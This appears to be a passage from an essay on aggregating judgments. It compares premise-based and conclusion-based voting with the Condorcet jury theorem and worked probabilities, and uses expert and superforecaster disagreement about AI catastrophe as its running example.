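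When Lewd and Prude disagree about who should read a book, the choice between personal freedom and unanimity is a moral one. For factual claims, as Dietrich and List point out, you want the method that is right more often. They leave open which method that is, because it depends on how good the experts and non-experts are and whether their mistakes are independent. They suggest working it out with a modified version of the Condorcet jury theorem, and cite Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006). According to the original theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

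Suppose three people judge two premises, and each person is right about each premise 70% of the time. The conclusion is true only if both premises are. The group can vote on each premise and draw the conclusion from the results, or each person can reach their own conclusion and then the group can vote on the conclusion.

| Premises that are true | Chance of the right conclusion if they vote on each premise | Chance if they vote on the conclusion |
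|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| Only one | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

If each premise is equally likely to be true or false, both methods are right about 81% of the time. But if the conclusion is that AI will cause a catastrophe, voting on the premises produces more false alarms, and voting on the conclusion misses more real dangers. If you think one of these mistakes is worse, you may have a reason to prefer the method that makes it less often, even if you expect both to be equally accurate.

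The difference is much bigger in a larger group. With 101 people, the majority is almost always right about each premise. But if both premises are true, each person has only a 49% chance of accepting both, so a vote on the conclusion is right only about 42% of the time. Adding people lowers that chance further, and so does adding premises. With six premises, each person would have to be right about each one at least 89% of the time for a true conclusion to have an even chance of winning the vote.

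Probabilities lose less information than votes. Someone who accepts five premises and narrowly rejects the sixth votes no on the conclusion, but might give it a probability of 30%, which an average would take into account. The calculation also assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If most of the 101 people have read the same mistaken essay about one premise, the majority will probably be wrong about it under either method.

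These people are also equally good at everything, so the comparison doesn't show when to follow specialists. Suppose instead that two specialists are each right 90% of the time about their own premise and 60% of the time about the other's. Each accepts their own premise and rejects the other's, so both reject the conclusion, as on the climate committee. If you start by giving each premise a 50% chance, its specialist's acceptance multiplies the odds by 9 and the other specialist's rejection multiplies them by two-thirds. Each premise then has odds of 6 to 1, or about an 86% chance of being true, so the conclusion has about a 73% chance, although both specialists reject it.

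If the specialists know a fair amount about each other's subjects, and are right 80% of the time about the other's premise, the chance that the conclusion is true falls to 48%. It also falls, to 36%, if the specialists are as in the original example but each premise starts with only a 20% chance of being true. Someone who starts from the view that the world usually changes slowly, as the sceptics in the 2023 debate did, will therefore find a unanimous rejection more convincing than someone who doesn't.

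For forecasts about AI, the specialists' advantage seems to be small. They did somewhat better than superforecasters in 2022, and the two groups have looked more like peers since. If each specialist is right 65% of the time about their own premise and 60% of the time about the other's, and you start at 50% for each premise, the conclusion has only about a 31% chance of being true. You would do better to accept the specialists' shared rejection of the conclusion than to accept the conclusion by combining the premises. The advantage may be much larger for experiments on present systems. Someone who has spent years training models could well be right about the next experimental result 90% of the time and still do little better than chance at predicting how a parliament would respond to it.
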